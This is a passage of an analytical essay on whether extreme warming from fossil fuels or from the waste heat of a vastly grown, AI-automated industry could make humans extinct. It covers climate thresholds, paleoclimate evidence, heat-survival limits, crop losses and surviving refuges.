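At that concentration, his 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C corresponds to a climate sensitivity of about 4.1°C, just above the top of the IPCC's likely range.

So burning the recoverable fuel would probably not reach any threshold in the table that applies to the Earth. The gap below the lowest threshold, 2,100, is narrow, and methane and other gases would help close it. But to reach that threshold, people would have to burn all the fuel, the oceans would have to absorb very little, and the most alarming model would have to be right.

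This safety depends on how much fuel can be extracted, as well as on physics. If people or machines could extract and burn all 18.6 trillion tonnes, and all the carbon stayed in the air, the carbon dioxide concentration would pass 9,000 parts per million. Nobody has a way to extract that much, and anyone with the technology to do it would presumably have easier sources of energy. Still, "recoverable" describes what people expect to be able to extract, and a much larger industry might be able to extract more.

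The emissions that climate scientists usually treat as the worst case are much lower than this. In SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP 8.5, people emit another 2.2 trillion tonnes of carbon by 2100, an average of almost three times today's rate. Modellers had to assume that the average income rises to about $140,000 a year and that people this rich still burn enormous amounts of coal. Meanwhile, the cost of solar power has fallen much faster than they expected. In nearly 3,000 projections for the 2010s, the fastest decline was under 6% a year, while the actual decline was 15% a year.

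Climate Action Tracker projects at most 3.4°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, which makes the pathway look even less likely. This is good evidence that the world is no longer heading for the highest pathways. It is weaker evidence about the next few centuries, because the projection ends in 2100 and is based on governments keeping their current policies.

### Clouds, permafrost and seabed methane

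Low clouds over the oceans cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Halstead says that if they broke up at 1,200 parts per million, as in the study by Schneider and colleagues, the extra 8°C of warming could arrive within years or decades, on top of about 5°C that would already have happened. 80,000 Hours reports that many scientists think the study's model is far too simple to be plausible, but that there is no scientific consensus yet.

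An effect of this size is conceivable. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that removing all low cloud would add 25 watts per square metre of heating. Using the rule of thumb of 0.77°C of warming per watt, 8°C of warming would require about 10 watts, or the loss of around two-fifths of the low cloud. The doubt is about whether the clouds would break up at all, and at what concentration of carbon dioxide.

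Cloud loss is also more dangerous than carbon dioxide in one respect, because it increases the sunlight Earth absorbs and so brings the planet closer to the 282-watt ceiling. If every low cloud vanished, Earth would absorb about 265 watts, which is still 17 below the ceiling. Goldblatt and Watson thought a runaway was conceivable if low clouds thinned while high clouds spread and trapped more heat, and they could not completely exclude it. Nobody has shown how burning fuel would cause that combination.

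The IPCC estimates that permanently frozen ground (permafrost) holds 1,460 to 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon. It estimates that methane clathrates, ice-like crystals under the ocean floor that trap methane, hold another 1,500 to 2,000 billion tonnes. 80,000 Hours cites these figures as tonnes of carbon dioxide, which understates the stores by a factor of nearly four.

The IPCC expects thawing permafrost to release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon per degree of warming, with a range of 3 to 42 billion. At 7°C of warming, that would be about 130 billion tonnes, which would add about 4% to the 3 trillion tonnes from burning fossil fuels. In the highest model estimates, permafrost releases up to 600 billion tonnes, which 80,000 Hours says would add about a degree of warming.

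Methane from the seabed would probably escape over centuries or millennia, and the IPCC thinks it unlikely to cause substantial warming in the next few centuries. 80,000 Hours adds that researchers have not studied this release very thoroughly. A slow release would be easier to adapt to, but it could prolong the heat.

If burning all the fuel caused 9.5°C of warming, and feedbacks from clouds and permafrost added 8°C and 1°C, the total would be 18.5°C. This is well above the 13°C of warming that 80,000 Hours considers as its worst case, and would bring Earth's average temperature to about 32°C.

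### What the Earth's hot past can show

The Earth has been hotter than that. Science News' *How hot can Earth get?* describes a 2024 reconstruction of temperatures over the past 485 million years by the geologist Brian Huber and colleagues. The hottest time was in the Cretaceous period, around 90 million years ago, when the surface averaged 36°C and the sea near the poles was 27°C. About 55 million years ago, the temperature rose by 5 to 8°C to as much as 34°C, and some species disappeared. There was no mass extinction during either hot period.

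This is strong evidence against a runaway at such temperatures. Periods with much more carbon dioxide also provide evidence. Goldblatt and colleagues note that the gas probably made up about a tenth of the atmosphere when the Earth thawed after being almost entirely frozen, more than 500 million years ago. The Sun was 6% dimmer then, which helped prevent a runaway. During the more recent Eocene, the Sun was only 1% dimmer and carbon dioxide was at a few thousand parts per million, but no runaway occurred.

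However, as Goldblatt and colleagues point out, a runaway would have sterilised the planet, so nobody could be here to find evidence of one. Even if most planets like the Earth had boiled at 36°C, people on the rest would all find that their own planet had survived. We also can't tell from the record how close the Earth came to one.

The record is more useful for testing particular models, because those tests don't depend on how many other planets became uninhabitable. Popp and colleagues' simulated planet had no stable climate between about 25 and 61°C. If Earth really spent long periods at 36°C, it can't have the same gap, so the most alarming threshold in the table probably doesn't apply to it.

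The evidence for a hotter Eocene makes a runaway less likely, but it also suggests that a given amount of coal might eventually cause more heat. Goldblatt and colleagues took the Eocene to be about 10°C warmer than today, and the newer figure of 34°C is almost twice as far above the present average. If the carbon dioxide level was 3,000 parts per million, that was 3.4 doublings above the pre-industrial level. The average temperature before industry was about 13.5°C, so each doubling would have caused about 6°C of warming, twice the usual estimate. Some of that warming would have come from slow changes, such as the loss of ice sheets, which the usual estimate excludes.

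Life has fared much worse when the temperature rose quickly. At the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, volcanoes in Siberia released enough carbon dioxide to warm the planet by up to 10°C, to an average of around 30°C, perhaps within 60,000 years. Science News reports that 95% of species in the sea and 70% of those on land died out. The Cretaceous peak was hotter, so heat alone can't explain why life fared so much worse in the Permian. The oceans lost their oxygen, bacteria filled them with poisonous hydrogen sulphide, and volcanic gases made the rain acidic.

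Warming of 10°C in 60,000 years is less than 0.002°C per decade. Human activity is now warming the planet about 160 times as fast, although parts of the Permian warming may have been much faster than the average. Halstead observes that hot or rapidly warming periods since the start of the Cretaceous, 145 million years ago, have not caused ecological disasters. He discusses a theory that life was more vulnerable before then, partly because the land had formed a single continent. If the theory is right, the Permian is a poor guide to what would happen now. But the planet did not warm as fast in any of the later warm periods as it is warming today, and all of them came before humans existed.

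## How much heat a far larger industry would release

The supply of fossil fuel limits how far carbon dioxide can warm the Earth, but it would not limit the waste heat from an economy that ran on nuclear fusion, whose fuel could last for millions of years. Industry would have to use about 330 times as much energy as it does now for its waste heat to warm the Earth by 10°C.

### Why using energy heats the planet

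Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A computer turns its electricity into heat almost at once. A car engine turns more than half the energy in its fuel into heat, and the rest moves the car until friction and air resistance turn that into heat too. The exceptions are small, such as the light that a lamp pointed at the sky sends into space, or the energy that a smelter stores in the aluminium it makes. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, treat waste heat as roughly equal to all the energy that people use.

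Better efficiency lets people do more with each joule, but the joule still ends up as heat. If every machine suddenly needed a tenth as much energy, any given amount of heating would arrive about a century later at 2.3% annual growth, or a little over three years later if industry doubled every year.

Unlike carbon dioxide, waste heat doesn't build up in the air. A power station's carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat for centuries after the station closes, but the station itself stops releasing heat when it shuts down. The oceans would cool slowly, but anyone able to switch off the machines could end the problem.

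### Which kinds of power add heat

Burning fossil fuels and running nuclear reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so the Earth has to get warmer to radiate it to space. Power beamed from solar panels in space has the same effect, because most of that sunlight would have missed the Earth. Wind turbines and dams use energy that sunlight has already delivered and that would have become heat anyway, so they add no extra heat.

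Solar panels on the ground usually add some heat, because they are darker than most of the surfaces they cover. The added heat is the light they absorb minus the light the surface would have absorbed without them. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes solar power as "thermodynamically safe" because it only redirects heat that is already here, which isn't quite right.

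Balbi and Lingam work out the best case, a panel that absorbs all the light and turns all of it into electricity. If it replaces a surface that reflects 30% of sunlight, as the Earth does overall, it adds 0.3 joules of heat for each joule of electricity. Real panels reflect some of the light and turn much less of it into electricity. One that reflects 5% and converts 20% would add as much heat as it produces electricity if it covered pale ground that reflected 25%, but only a quarter as much if it covered dark forest that reflected 10%. A fusion plant would probably add more heat per joule of electricity than the panel in either place, because it would lose much of its heat in generating the electricity.

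The supply of land also limits ground solar. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026) that panels on all the world's land would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, 300 times what people use today. If the panels reflected 5% of the light where the land had reflected 20%, they would heat the Earth by up to 9 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe. That might cause nearly 7°C of warming, but by then the panels would already have covered all farmland and cities.

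Fusion has no comparable limit. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, contains more than 20 million times as much energy as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium in the ground. By its figures, an economy using 330 times as much energy as today's could run on deuterium for about 75 million years, but on the other fuels for only about three years. Most of the energy in those other fuels is in coal that people may never be able to extract. But nobody has built a commercial fusion plant. If nobody ever does, a very large economy would have to rely mainly on sunlight.

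### How much growth it would take

People use about 633 billion billion joules a year, which is about 20 terawatts, or trillion watts. The Earth's surface covers 510 trillion square metres:

20 / 510 ≈ 0.039 watts per square metre

This is little more than 1% of the 3.10 watts of forcing from all human activity. At 0.77°C per watt, it would eventually warm the planet by 0.03°C. To find what 10°C would take:

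10 / 0.77 ≈ 13 watts per square metre

13 / 0.039 ≈ 330 times present energy use

This assumes that all the extra power comes from sources that add new heat, such as fusion.

A runaway greenhouse would take more heat, about 1,100 times present energy use, to fill the gap of 43 watts per square metre between what the Earth absorbs and what a steam atmosphere can emit. In Goldblatt and colleagues' model, the safety margin was at most 24 watts, so about 600 times present energy use would be enough. Leconte and colleagues' threshold of 10% more sunlight gives about the same figure. Wolf and Toon's model climate remained stable with 21% more sunlight, or about 50 watts, which implies that energy use could grow nearly 1,300-fold without starting a runaway.

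| Growth in energy use | 330 times (10°C) | 600 times (runaway in some models) | 1,100 times (fills the 43-watt gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 580 years | 640 years | 700 years |
| 2.3% a year | 255 years | 280 years | 310 years |
| Doubling every two years | 17 years | 18 years | 20 years |
| Doubling every year | 8.4 years | 9.2 years | 10.1 years |

Growth of 2.3% a year multiplies energy use by ten each century. That rate is close to the average since 1964, which Nachtrieb and Smith put at 2.1%.

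The table shows when industry would release enough heat to warm the planet by 10°C, but the warming itself would come later. The Earth now has a heat surplus of 1.12 watts per square metre and is warming by about 0.027°C a year, so a surplus of 13 watts would at first warm it by about 0.3°C a year. If industry stopped growing at that point, most of the 10°C of warming would take decades. If industry kept doubling every year, the planet would be 10°C hotter four or five years after the heat release reached 13 watts.

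The rule of thumb could be badly wrong at 13 watts. In simulations by Popp and colleagues, the climate became unstable at about 12°C hotter than today. If waste heat had already warmed the planet by 10°C, it might therefore keep heating even if industry grew only a little more.

Balbi and Lingam use a formula that errs in the other direction, underestimating warming because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. It gives 0.36°C of warming for 1.2 watts per square metre, while the rule of thumb gives 0.92°C. They compare their result with climate simulations that found 0.44 to 0.54°C, but those simulations released the heat in the United States and western Europe, and much of it would have spread elsewhere. By their formula, 10°C of warming would take about 35 watts per square metre, or almost 900 times present energy use, compared with 330 times by the rule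 of thumb. If industry doubles every year, it would grow from the lower figure to the higher one in less than a year and a half.

### A thousand years at 1% growth

Balbi and Lingam estimated how long an Earth-like planet could support a civilisation whose energy use kept growing. Their lower threshold was 6°C of warming, which one set of models suggests could destroy much of the world's biodiversity if it happened quickly. Their higher threshold was 42°C, at which they expect a moist greenhouse. They found that growth of about 1% a year would make a planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

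The paper's projection starts in about 1800, when people used around 6,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year. By 2022 they used 180,000. That rise was much faster than 1% a year, so less time is left than the headline figure suggests. By the paper's formula, warming of 6°C would take about 520 times today's energy use, some 630 years away at 1% growth. By the rule of thumb, it would take about 200 times today's use, or 530 years. But losing much of the world's biodiversity is far short of losing every human, so reaching the lower threshold would be little evidence of human extinction.

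They think a civilisation could avoid overheating its planet by limiting its growth or moving its industry elsewhere. Slower growth only delays the problem, because halving the growth rate doubles the time available. Energy use on the planet would eventually have to level off below the dangerous range.

Moving industry into space would let it release its heat away from Earth. Zhu and Zhu warn that computers are harder to cool in space than people imagine, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. They think orbiting data centres that used gigawatts of power would need radiators covering several square kilometres. Launching them would also release heat on Earth. These are real problems today, but they would probably be minor for an economy hundreds of times larger.

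Balbi and Lingam also mention blocking some of the sunlight, with shades in space or particles in the air. Cancelling 13 watts of waste heat would require cutting the sunlight Earth absorbs by about 5%. As with aerosol spraying, the heat would return if the shade failed, but a disaster big enough to destroy the shade might also shut down the industry, ending the waste heat.

An economy big enough to overheat the Earth could therefore probably prevent that warming. The 10°C figure is how much the Earth would warm if whoever controls that economy made no effort to prevent it.

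### Today's data centres and two countdowns

The computers that run AI release very little heat on a planetary scale. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). This averages 55 billion watts, or about 0.0001 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough to warm the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. To reach 13 watts per square metre on their own, data centres would have to grow about 120,000-fold, or 17 doublings. For now, the carbon dioxide from their power stations is a bigger climate problem than their heat.

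Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, give a far more alarming picture. They say that the Earth will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years, and that this will cause an irreversible collapse of the world's ecosystems. They take the threshold to be 1.5°C of warming and put the Earth about 0.3°C below it. They estimate that closing this gap would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules, and that the planet is gaining 2.19 × 10²² joules a year:

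1.42 × 10²³ / 2.19 × 10²² ≈ 6.5 years

The second number is the Earth's entire energy imbalance, and greenhouse gases are the main cause of it. All human energy use comes to about 3% of it, and data centres to less than 0.01%. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that the 6.5-year figure is for a world without AI, and that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor". But they also call the whole imbalance waste heat, which could mislead readers into thinking that more efficient machines could remove most of it. Even if people stopped using energy altogether, removing their waste heat would by itself barely reduce the imbalance.

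They say that heat from unrestrained computing could shorten the countdown to four or five years. Even to shorten it to five, AI would have to add an average of 6.5 × 10²¹ joules of heat a year, which is ten times as much energy as the world now uses and about 3,700 times as much as data centres use.

The date may be about right. On Forster and colleagues' figures, human-caused warming would pass 1.5°C in about 2030, but greenhouse gases would cause this with or without AI. 1.5°C is also a goal that governments set, and the calculation gives no reason to expect ecosystems to collapse at that temperature.

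Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after 67 years of 15% annual growth. This would take about 22,000 times today's energy use. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, correctly objects that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it reached 100°C. By the rule of thumb, the same growth would release enough heat for 10°C of warming after 39 years.

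The growth rate is the weaker part of their countdown. They take 15% from the recent growth of AI's electricity demand, but apply it to all human energy use, including fuel for cars and steelworks. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, on their own figures. If data centres' energy use grew by 15% a year and nothing else grew, it would take about 78 years for data centres to reach 13 watts per square metre. Nobody knows whether they could keep growing that fast for so long. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list several things that might slow the growth, including expensive electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data.

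### How fast machines could multiply

Industry would grow much faster than any of these trends if machines could build more machines without human labour. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this to happen in stages. At first, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace the workers, and robot-run factories make more robots and factories. Eventually, very small machines might build things even faster.

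Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots would at first double in number about once a year. One of their methods starts from American manufacturers, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI would cut this to a year or less. Their other method is based on a robot's wages. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but the cost of quickly building new factories brings the estimated doubling time back to about a year.

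They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, and energy use grows in step, a 330-fold increase would take about five years instead of 8.4. In the long run they think doublings might take only days or weeks, because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. They call their work a rough research note, and the animal comparison is weak evidence because animals can reproduce without building anything like a chip factory.

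Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar starting rate from better data. He uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the whole system could copy itself if machines did all the work. He finds that output could double about once a year with 2017 technology. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because new factories are of little use without new workers. The automated economy would still double every 20 months if people consumed half its output.

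However, these rates apply only once machines have rebuilt the economy for growth, which would take time. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If all energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, it would reach 330 times its present level about 12 years after AI became able to do people's cognitive work. He thinks doublings would take closer to two years without fossil fuels. If the yearly doublings took that long instead, the total would be about 19 years.

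Waste heat equal to about 5% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would be enough for 10°C of warming. Davidson and Hadshar underestimate this danger. They think energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and warn that the Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced much more energy than it receives from the Sun. Their estimate of how many robots the planet could support assumes that the robots use 5% of all incoming sunlight, which is about 500 times present energy use. If that power came from fusion instead, the same rule of thumb would give about 15°C of warming.

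The fastest kind of growth might also produce less heat than these figures suggest. In Part 4 of his series, Binder calculates that an extremely light, short-lived solar power system could within weeks generate enough energy to copy itself. He thinks fission and fusion are poorly suited to such rapid growth because the plants are large and slow to build. Industry might therefore begin by covering the land with solar panels, and need fusion or power from space only when the land ran out.

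### What might slow it down

People who build power systems today would find a yearly doubling hard to imagine. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI's Supply Chain Problem* reports that buyers wait about two and a half years for a large power transformer, and that gas turbine manufacturers are sold out well into the late 2020s. These waits occur because demand has outgrown what the factories can supply. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if robots could build more of those factories, though somebody would still have to build the first ones.

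Computer chips might be a harder bottleneck to overcome, because making the most advanced ones requires very complicated machines with long lead times. Readers raised this in the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, which sets out Binder's calculation in more detail. The author replies that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could spend far more on them without slowing much. This addresses the cost of chips better than the lead times, and the author concedes that one of the larger sectors in the data could contain a hidden bottleneck.

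Raw materials could also run short. Binder calculates that his solar design would use up today's known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, only five times present energy use, and tin at about 1,000. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater and might find a design without caesium. Davidson and Hadshar point out that shortages have never capped economic growth. But energy use has grown only about 30-fold since 1800, so there is no precedent for a 330-fold increase, let alone one within a couple of decades.

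A few jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers stopped it. The extra heat from that growth would warm the planet by only about 0.6°C. His argument supports 330-fold growth only if machines take over nearly all of the remaining tasks along the way, as he expects.

It is also unclear who would want that much industry. One reader of Part 1 asked who would be buying a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose tenfold and all of it was new heat, the Earth would warm by about 0.3°C. Reaching the 10°C level would take another 33-fold growth in industry, which human comfort alone is unlikely to require. Another reader suggested that rivals might build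 that much industry in an economic or military arms race, which has no natural stopping point.

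## Whether people could survive in a much hotter world

If the Earth warmed by 10°C, whether from waste heat or fossil fuels, some regions would at times be too hot for even a healthy person to survive outdoors. That probably wouldn't kill everyone, because people could cool their homes or move somewhere cooler, though they would need energy and land to do so.

### How heat kills

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat. If a 70-kilogram body couldn't shed any of it, it would warm by about 1°C every 40 minutes, from its normal 37°C to a lethal 42°C in about three and a half hours. Many people die before they get that hot, because heat strains the heart, lungs and kidneys. *How heat kills*, a guide from the energy-access organisation SEforALL, explains that hot nights stop the body from recovering, which is partly why long heatwaves are so much deadlier than single hot days.

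In hot weather, people cool down mainly by sweating, which works less well in humid air. The wet-bulb temperature is the lowest temperature that evaporation can cool something to, and scientists measure it by wrapping a thermometer in wet cloth and blowing air over it. It equals the ordinary air temperature at 100% humidity but can be 20°C lower in desert air.

The best-known limit on the heat people can survive comes from *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010). Heat flows out of the body only if the skin is cooler than the core, so the skin normally stays at 35°C or below. If the wet-bulb temperature is above 35°C, sweating cannot keep the skin that cool. People can store heat for a few hours and recover later, but the wet-bulb temperature usually falls by only 2 or 3°C on the nights between very humid days. Sherwood and Huber concluded that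 people could not survive a six-hour peak wet-bulb temperature much above 35°C, though they thought the limit could be off by a degree or two. Even that limit assumes a person resting naked in the shade, soaked with water and exposed to a gale.

In their data for 1999 to 2008, the wet-bulb temperature never passed 31°C anywhere, and the most common yearly peak was 26 to 27°C. Hot, humid air rises and forms storms that cool the ground, which may be why the peaks are so similar across the world. In their climate model, the peaks rose by 0.75°C for each degree of global warming, so the warming needed to reach 35°C is roughly:

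(35 − 30) / 0.75 ≈ 7°C for the most humid places

(35 − 26.5) / 0.75 ≈ 11°C for places with the most common peak

Sherwood and Huber therefore expected small zones to pass the limit at about 7°C of warming, and most places where people now live to pass it at 11 to 12°C. They measured warming from about 2000, so the figures would be almost a degree higher if measured from preindustrial times. Weather stations have since recorded a few hours above 35°C, including in parts of the Persian Gulf. Sherwood and Huber's data had only one reading every six hours, so they could have missed such short peaks.

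### Tests on people

Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021) were the first to test this limit on people, in *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*. They recruited 24 healthy adults aged 18 to 34, who wore T-shirts and shorts and pedalled very gently in a heated chamber. Each had swallowed a capsule that measured core temperature. After half an hour, the researchers began raising either the heat or the humidity every five minutes, until the volunteer's core temperature started to climb. They ran six versions of the test, with eight or nine people in each.

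All the volunteers reached their limit below a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. The average limit was 30.6°C in humid air and between 25.8 and 27.8°C in drier air at 44 to 51°C, because the drier air heated their skin faster than their sweat could cool it.

*Why not 35°C?* (Vecellio, Huber and Kenney, 2024) explains that real people wear clothes and can't sweat without limit. But the volunteers all lived in Pennsylvania and weren't used to extreme heat. People who live in hot places sweat more effectively and start with a lower core temperature, so they might do better. The chamber also had very little wind, which made it harder to cool down, though it had no hot sun.

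People can survive for hours past one of these limits. Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, measured the limits of 12 volunteers, which were around 32.3°C, then exposed each volunteer to conditions above and below their own limit for up to nine hours. At about 33.7°C, their core temperature rose steadily and would have reached 40.2°C, a level associated with heat stroke, within ten hours. At about 30.9°C it still rose, but so slowly that reaching 40.2°C would have taken more than a day. Someone who could cool down for part of each day might therefore survive a long spell at 31°C.

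| Source | Who | What happens at the limit | Wet-bulb temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and Huber | Anyone, in ideal conditions | Death after several hours | About 35°C |
| Vecellio and colleagues | Young adults in humid air | Core temperature starts to climb | 30.6°C |
| Vecellio and colleagues | Young adults in hot, dry air | Core temperature starts to climb | 25.8 to 27.8°C |
| Meade and colleagues | Volunteers in humid air | Core temperature starts to climb | About 32.3°C |

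Models of survival also give different limits. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* calculates limits of 25.8 to 34.1°C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7°C for older ones, with the lowest figures in dry heat. *HomoTherm* compares four models of a person who can sweat freely, and three of them put the limit above 37°C. One reason is that *HomoTherm*'s own model lets the body settle at a higher temperature instead of fixing the skin at 35°C.

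### Deaths in real heatwaves

Researchers used a model of this kind to study six past heatwaves and found that each included conditions that older people could not survive in direct sun. Australian National University's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026) reports that the wet-bulb temperature stayed below 31°C in all six. In Phoenix, Arizona, it peaked at only 24.3°C, although the air reached almost 47°C. According to Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026), Phoenix and the Pakistani city of Larkana also had periods that older people could not have survived even in the shade. Yet most older people in Phoenix survived, presumably because they were in air-conditioned buildings.

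The most dangerous heat also doesn't always occur where wet-bulb temperatures are highest. *Reclassifying lethal heat* examined 125,411 hot spells in 140 cities and found that most of the lethal ones were below high wet-bulb thresholds. Some were lethal because the temperature rose abruptly above what residents were used to.

For example, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues, in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, estimate that heat killed 50,391 people in 854 European cities in the summer of 2026, and that climate change caused about two-thirds of these deaths. These cities hold about 40% of the population of the EU, Britain, Norway and Switzerland (Beament, 2026, *European summer 'deadliest' for heatwaves*), or a little over 200 million people, so heat killed about 1 in 4,000 of them.

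Preparation can greatly reduce deaths from extreme heat. After a heatwave in 2003, France required nursing homes to have air-conditioned rooms and told health workers to check on frail people. In Grist's *The world is adapting to extreme heat but not nearly fast enough*, the climate scientist Christopher Callahan says a given heatwave is now "much less deadly in France than it was before". But one of his studies found that if countries keep adapting at the pace of recent decades, they will prevent only about 1 in 10 of the deaths otherwise expected.

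This is good evidence that a hotter world would kill many people who could have been saved, but much weaker evidence that humans would go extinct, because that would require the best-protected people to die too.

### Living beyond the limit

A naked person would quickly freeze to death in a Siberian winter, but people have lived in Siberia for thousands of years. Likewise, a heat limit for unprotected bodies doesn't by itself show that a place is uninhabitable. As *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* points out, the 35°C wet-bulb threshold understates the danger to old or working people but can overstate it for people protected by technology.

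People already live in extreme heat in Dhahran, on the Gulf coast of Saudi Arabia. 80,000 Hours quotes John Hagner, who lived there, as saying that the worst days felt like having a hot wet towel pressed over his whole head. People avoided going outside, and in the summers he and his friends became nocturnal. Elsewhere in the Gulf, air temperatures can exceed 50°C, and *Heat-Related Emergencies in the Gulf Region* reports that cases of heatstroke and kidney failure rise sharply in the region's hospitals during the hottest months. Millions of people still live in the region's cities.

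A long power cut there would be dangerous because air conditioners would stop and the desalination plants that supply much of the drinking water would need backup power. In Meade's trial, healthy volunteers at a wet-bulb temperature of 33.7°C were on course for heat stroke within ten hours, so a 24-hour power cut could kill people if the wet-bulb temperature stayed that high. Battery-powered fans might not help. *Thermal and Perceptual Responses of Older Adults With Fan Use* cites an earlier finding that fans reduced the strain on older people's hearts in humid heat but tripled it in very hot, dry heat. Today, people in the Gulf can usually drive somewhere that still has power. Sherwood and Huber warn that in a much hotter world, power failures would threaten lives across much larger areas.

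Cooling everyone would take a lot of electricity, but not an impossible amount. If each person needed 500 watts, all day and all year, to keep one well-insulated room cool, 8 billion people would need 4 terawatts, a fifth of all the energy people use now. The main obstacle is that many people couldn't pay for it. Sherwood and Huber point out that air conditioning wouldn't protect outdoor workers, most livestock or wild plants and animals, and that it would regularly confine people to their homes. They think it improbable that such measures would be satisfying, affordable and effective "for most of humanity". Billions of people could die as a result, but hundreds of millions could still survive.

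Some protection needs no power. The temperature a few metres underground stays close to the area's yearly average, so a deep cellar in a cool region could protect people during a heatwave. Farmers could avoid the sun by working at night, though this would help less in humid places, where the nights are nearly as bad as the days.

People could also move. Sherwood and Huber thought that 10°C of warming would cut the amount of habitable land nearly in half, which leaves a huge area. 80,000 Hours expects that at 13°C, outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for about half the year in today's temperate regions. People who moved towards the poles would still face some dangerous days. In Sherwood and Huber's simulation of a world about 10°C hotter, even Siberia had wet-bulb peaks higher than any in today's tropics, which means above 31°C. Judging by the Penn State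 volunteers' limits, a young adult's body would start to overheat at that level. However, their model overestimated humidity in some mid-latitude regions, so it may exaggerate the problem.

The distant past suggests that the poles could stay liveable in a world hotter than that. Even at the Cretaceous peak, the sea near the poles was only about as warm as tropical seas are today. Mammals also survived the hot Eocene, when Sherwood and Huber think the wet-bulb temperature may have reached 36°C in some places. The larger kinds weighed about a tenth as much as their later relatives, perhaps because small bodies shed heat more easily or because food was scarce. Humans couldn't evolve smaller bodies within a few decades, but they could build shelters. Neither smaller bodies nor shelters would help in a moist greenhouse averaging around 60°C, where even the poles would be far too hot.

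### Growing food

Crops have heat limits too, and farmers can't cool whole fields. Rice, maize and wheat die at temperatures somewhere between about 43 and 48°C, with rice the most sensitive. Harvests fail at lower temperatures, because a few very hot days around flowering can stop the grain from forming. 80,000 Hours thinks that more than 10°C of warming would probably destroy farming in India and places with a similar climate.

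Farmers would adapt by planting different varieties, changing their planting dates or no longer growing some crops. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) estimates how much this would help, using harvests of six staple crops in more than 12,000 regions. It finds that even with adaptation, each degree of global warming would reduce production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. In its high-emissions scenario, adaptation and rising incomes offset about a third of the losses by the end of the century.

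If losses continued at that rate, 13°C of warming would cost:

13 × 4.4% ≈ 57% of recommended calories

This is a very rough guess, because their data include no farms in a world that hot. Losses might speed up once temperatures were high enough to kill crops. But better seeds and equipment would keep raising yields, and people could eat the large amount of grain they now feed to animals. Halstead cites projections in which people eat more on average than today even with 4°C of warming, because farming improves faster than the climate damages it.

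New farmland could replace some of what people lost. Much of Canada and Russia is now too cold for crops, and warming would lengthen the growing season there. But much of the far north has thin or waterlogged soil, and farmers would need roads, storage and machinery, which are scarce there. Changes in rainfall could also ruin land that was otherwise suitable. Halstead notes that a collapse of the Atlantic current that warms northern Europe would make the lands around the North Atlantic cooler and drier, and would probably weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa.

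The estimate that a 13°C world would kill hundreds of millions of people rests on very little research. It is the best guess of one unnamed expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours. Halstead also finds hundreds of millions of deaths plausible at about this level of warming, but he says the effects of such extreme warming "have not been studied", and he helped 80,000 Hours with its profile. Richards and colleagues' starvation model, which assumes very little adaptation, gives 5 or 6 billion deaths. A reasonable range of estimates is therefore very wide, though even the highest leaves at least 2 billion people alive.

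For starvation to cause extinction, almost every harvest would have to fail. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland and about 8 billion people, or 0.2 hectares per person. If 99.9% of that land became useless, the rest could still feed about 8 million people at present yields. They would have to defend it from other hungry people, and the fighting might ruin some of it, but 8 million is far more people than the species needs to survive.

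### Every refuge would have to fail

In Scientific American, Vermeer gives no source or calculation for the estimate that a few thousand people could revive the species. The number needed would depend on the circumstances. Five thousand people living near each other could find partners and share skills, but the same number scattered across the world in groups of ten might die out within a few generations.

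If a few thousand is about right, then extinction requires fewer than one person in a million to survive, and no group of survivors to recover. Suppose there are 20 possible refuges, such as valleys in Alaska, Patagonia and Siberia, and each has an 80% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing them all is:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1 in 87

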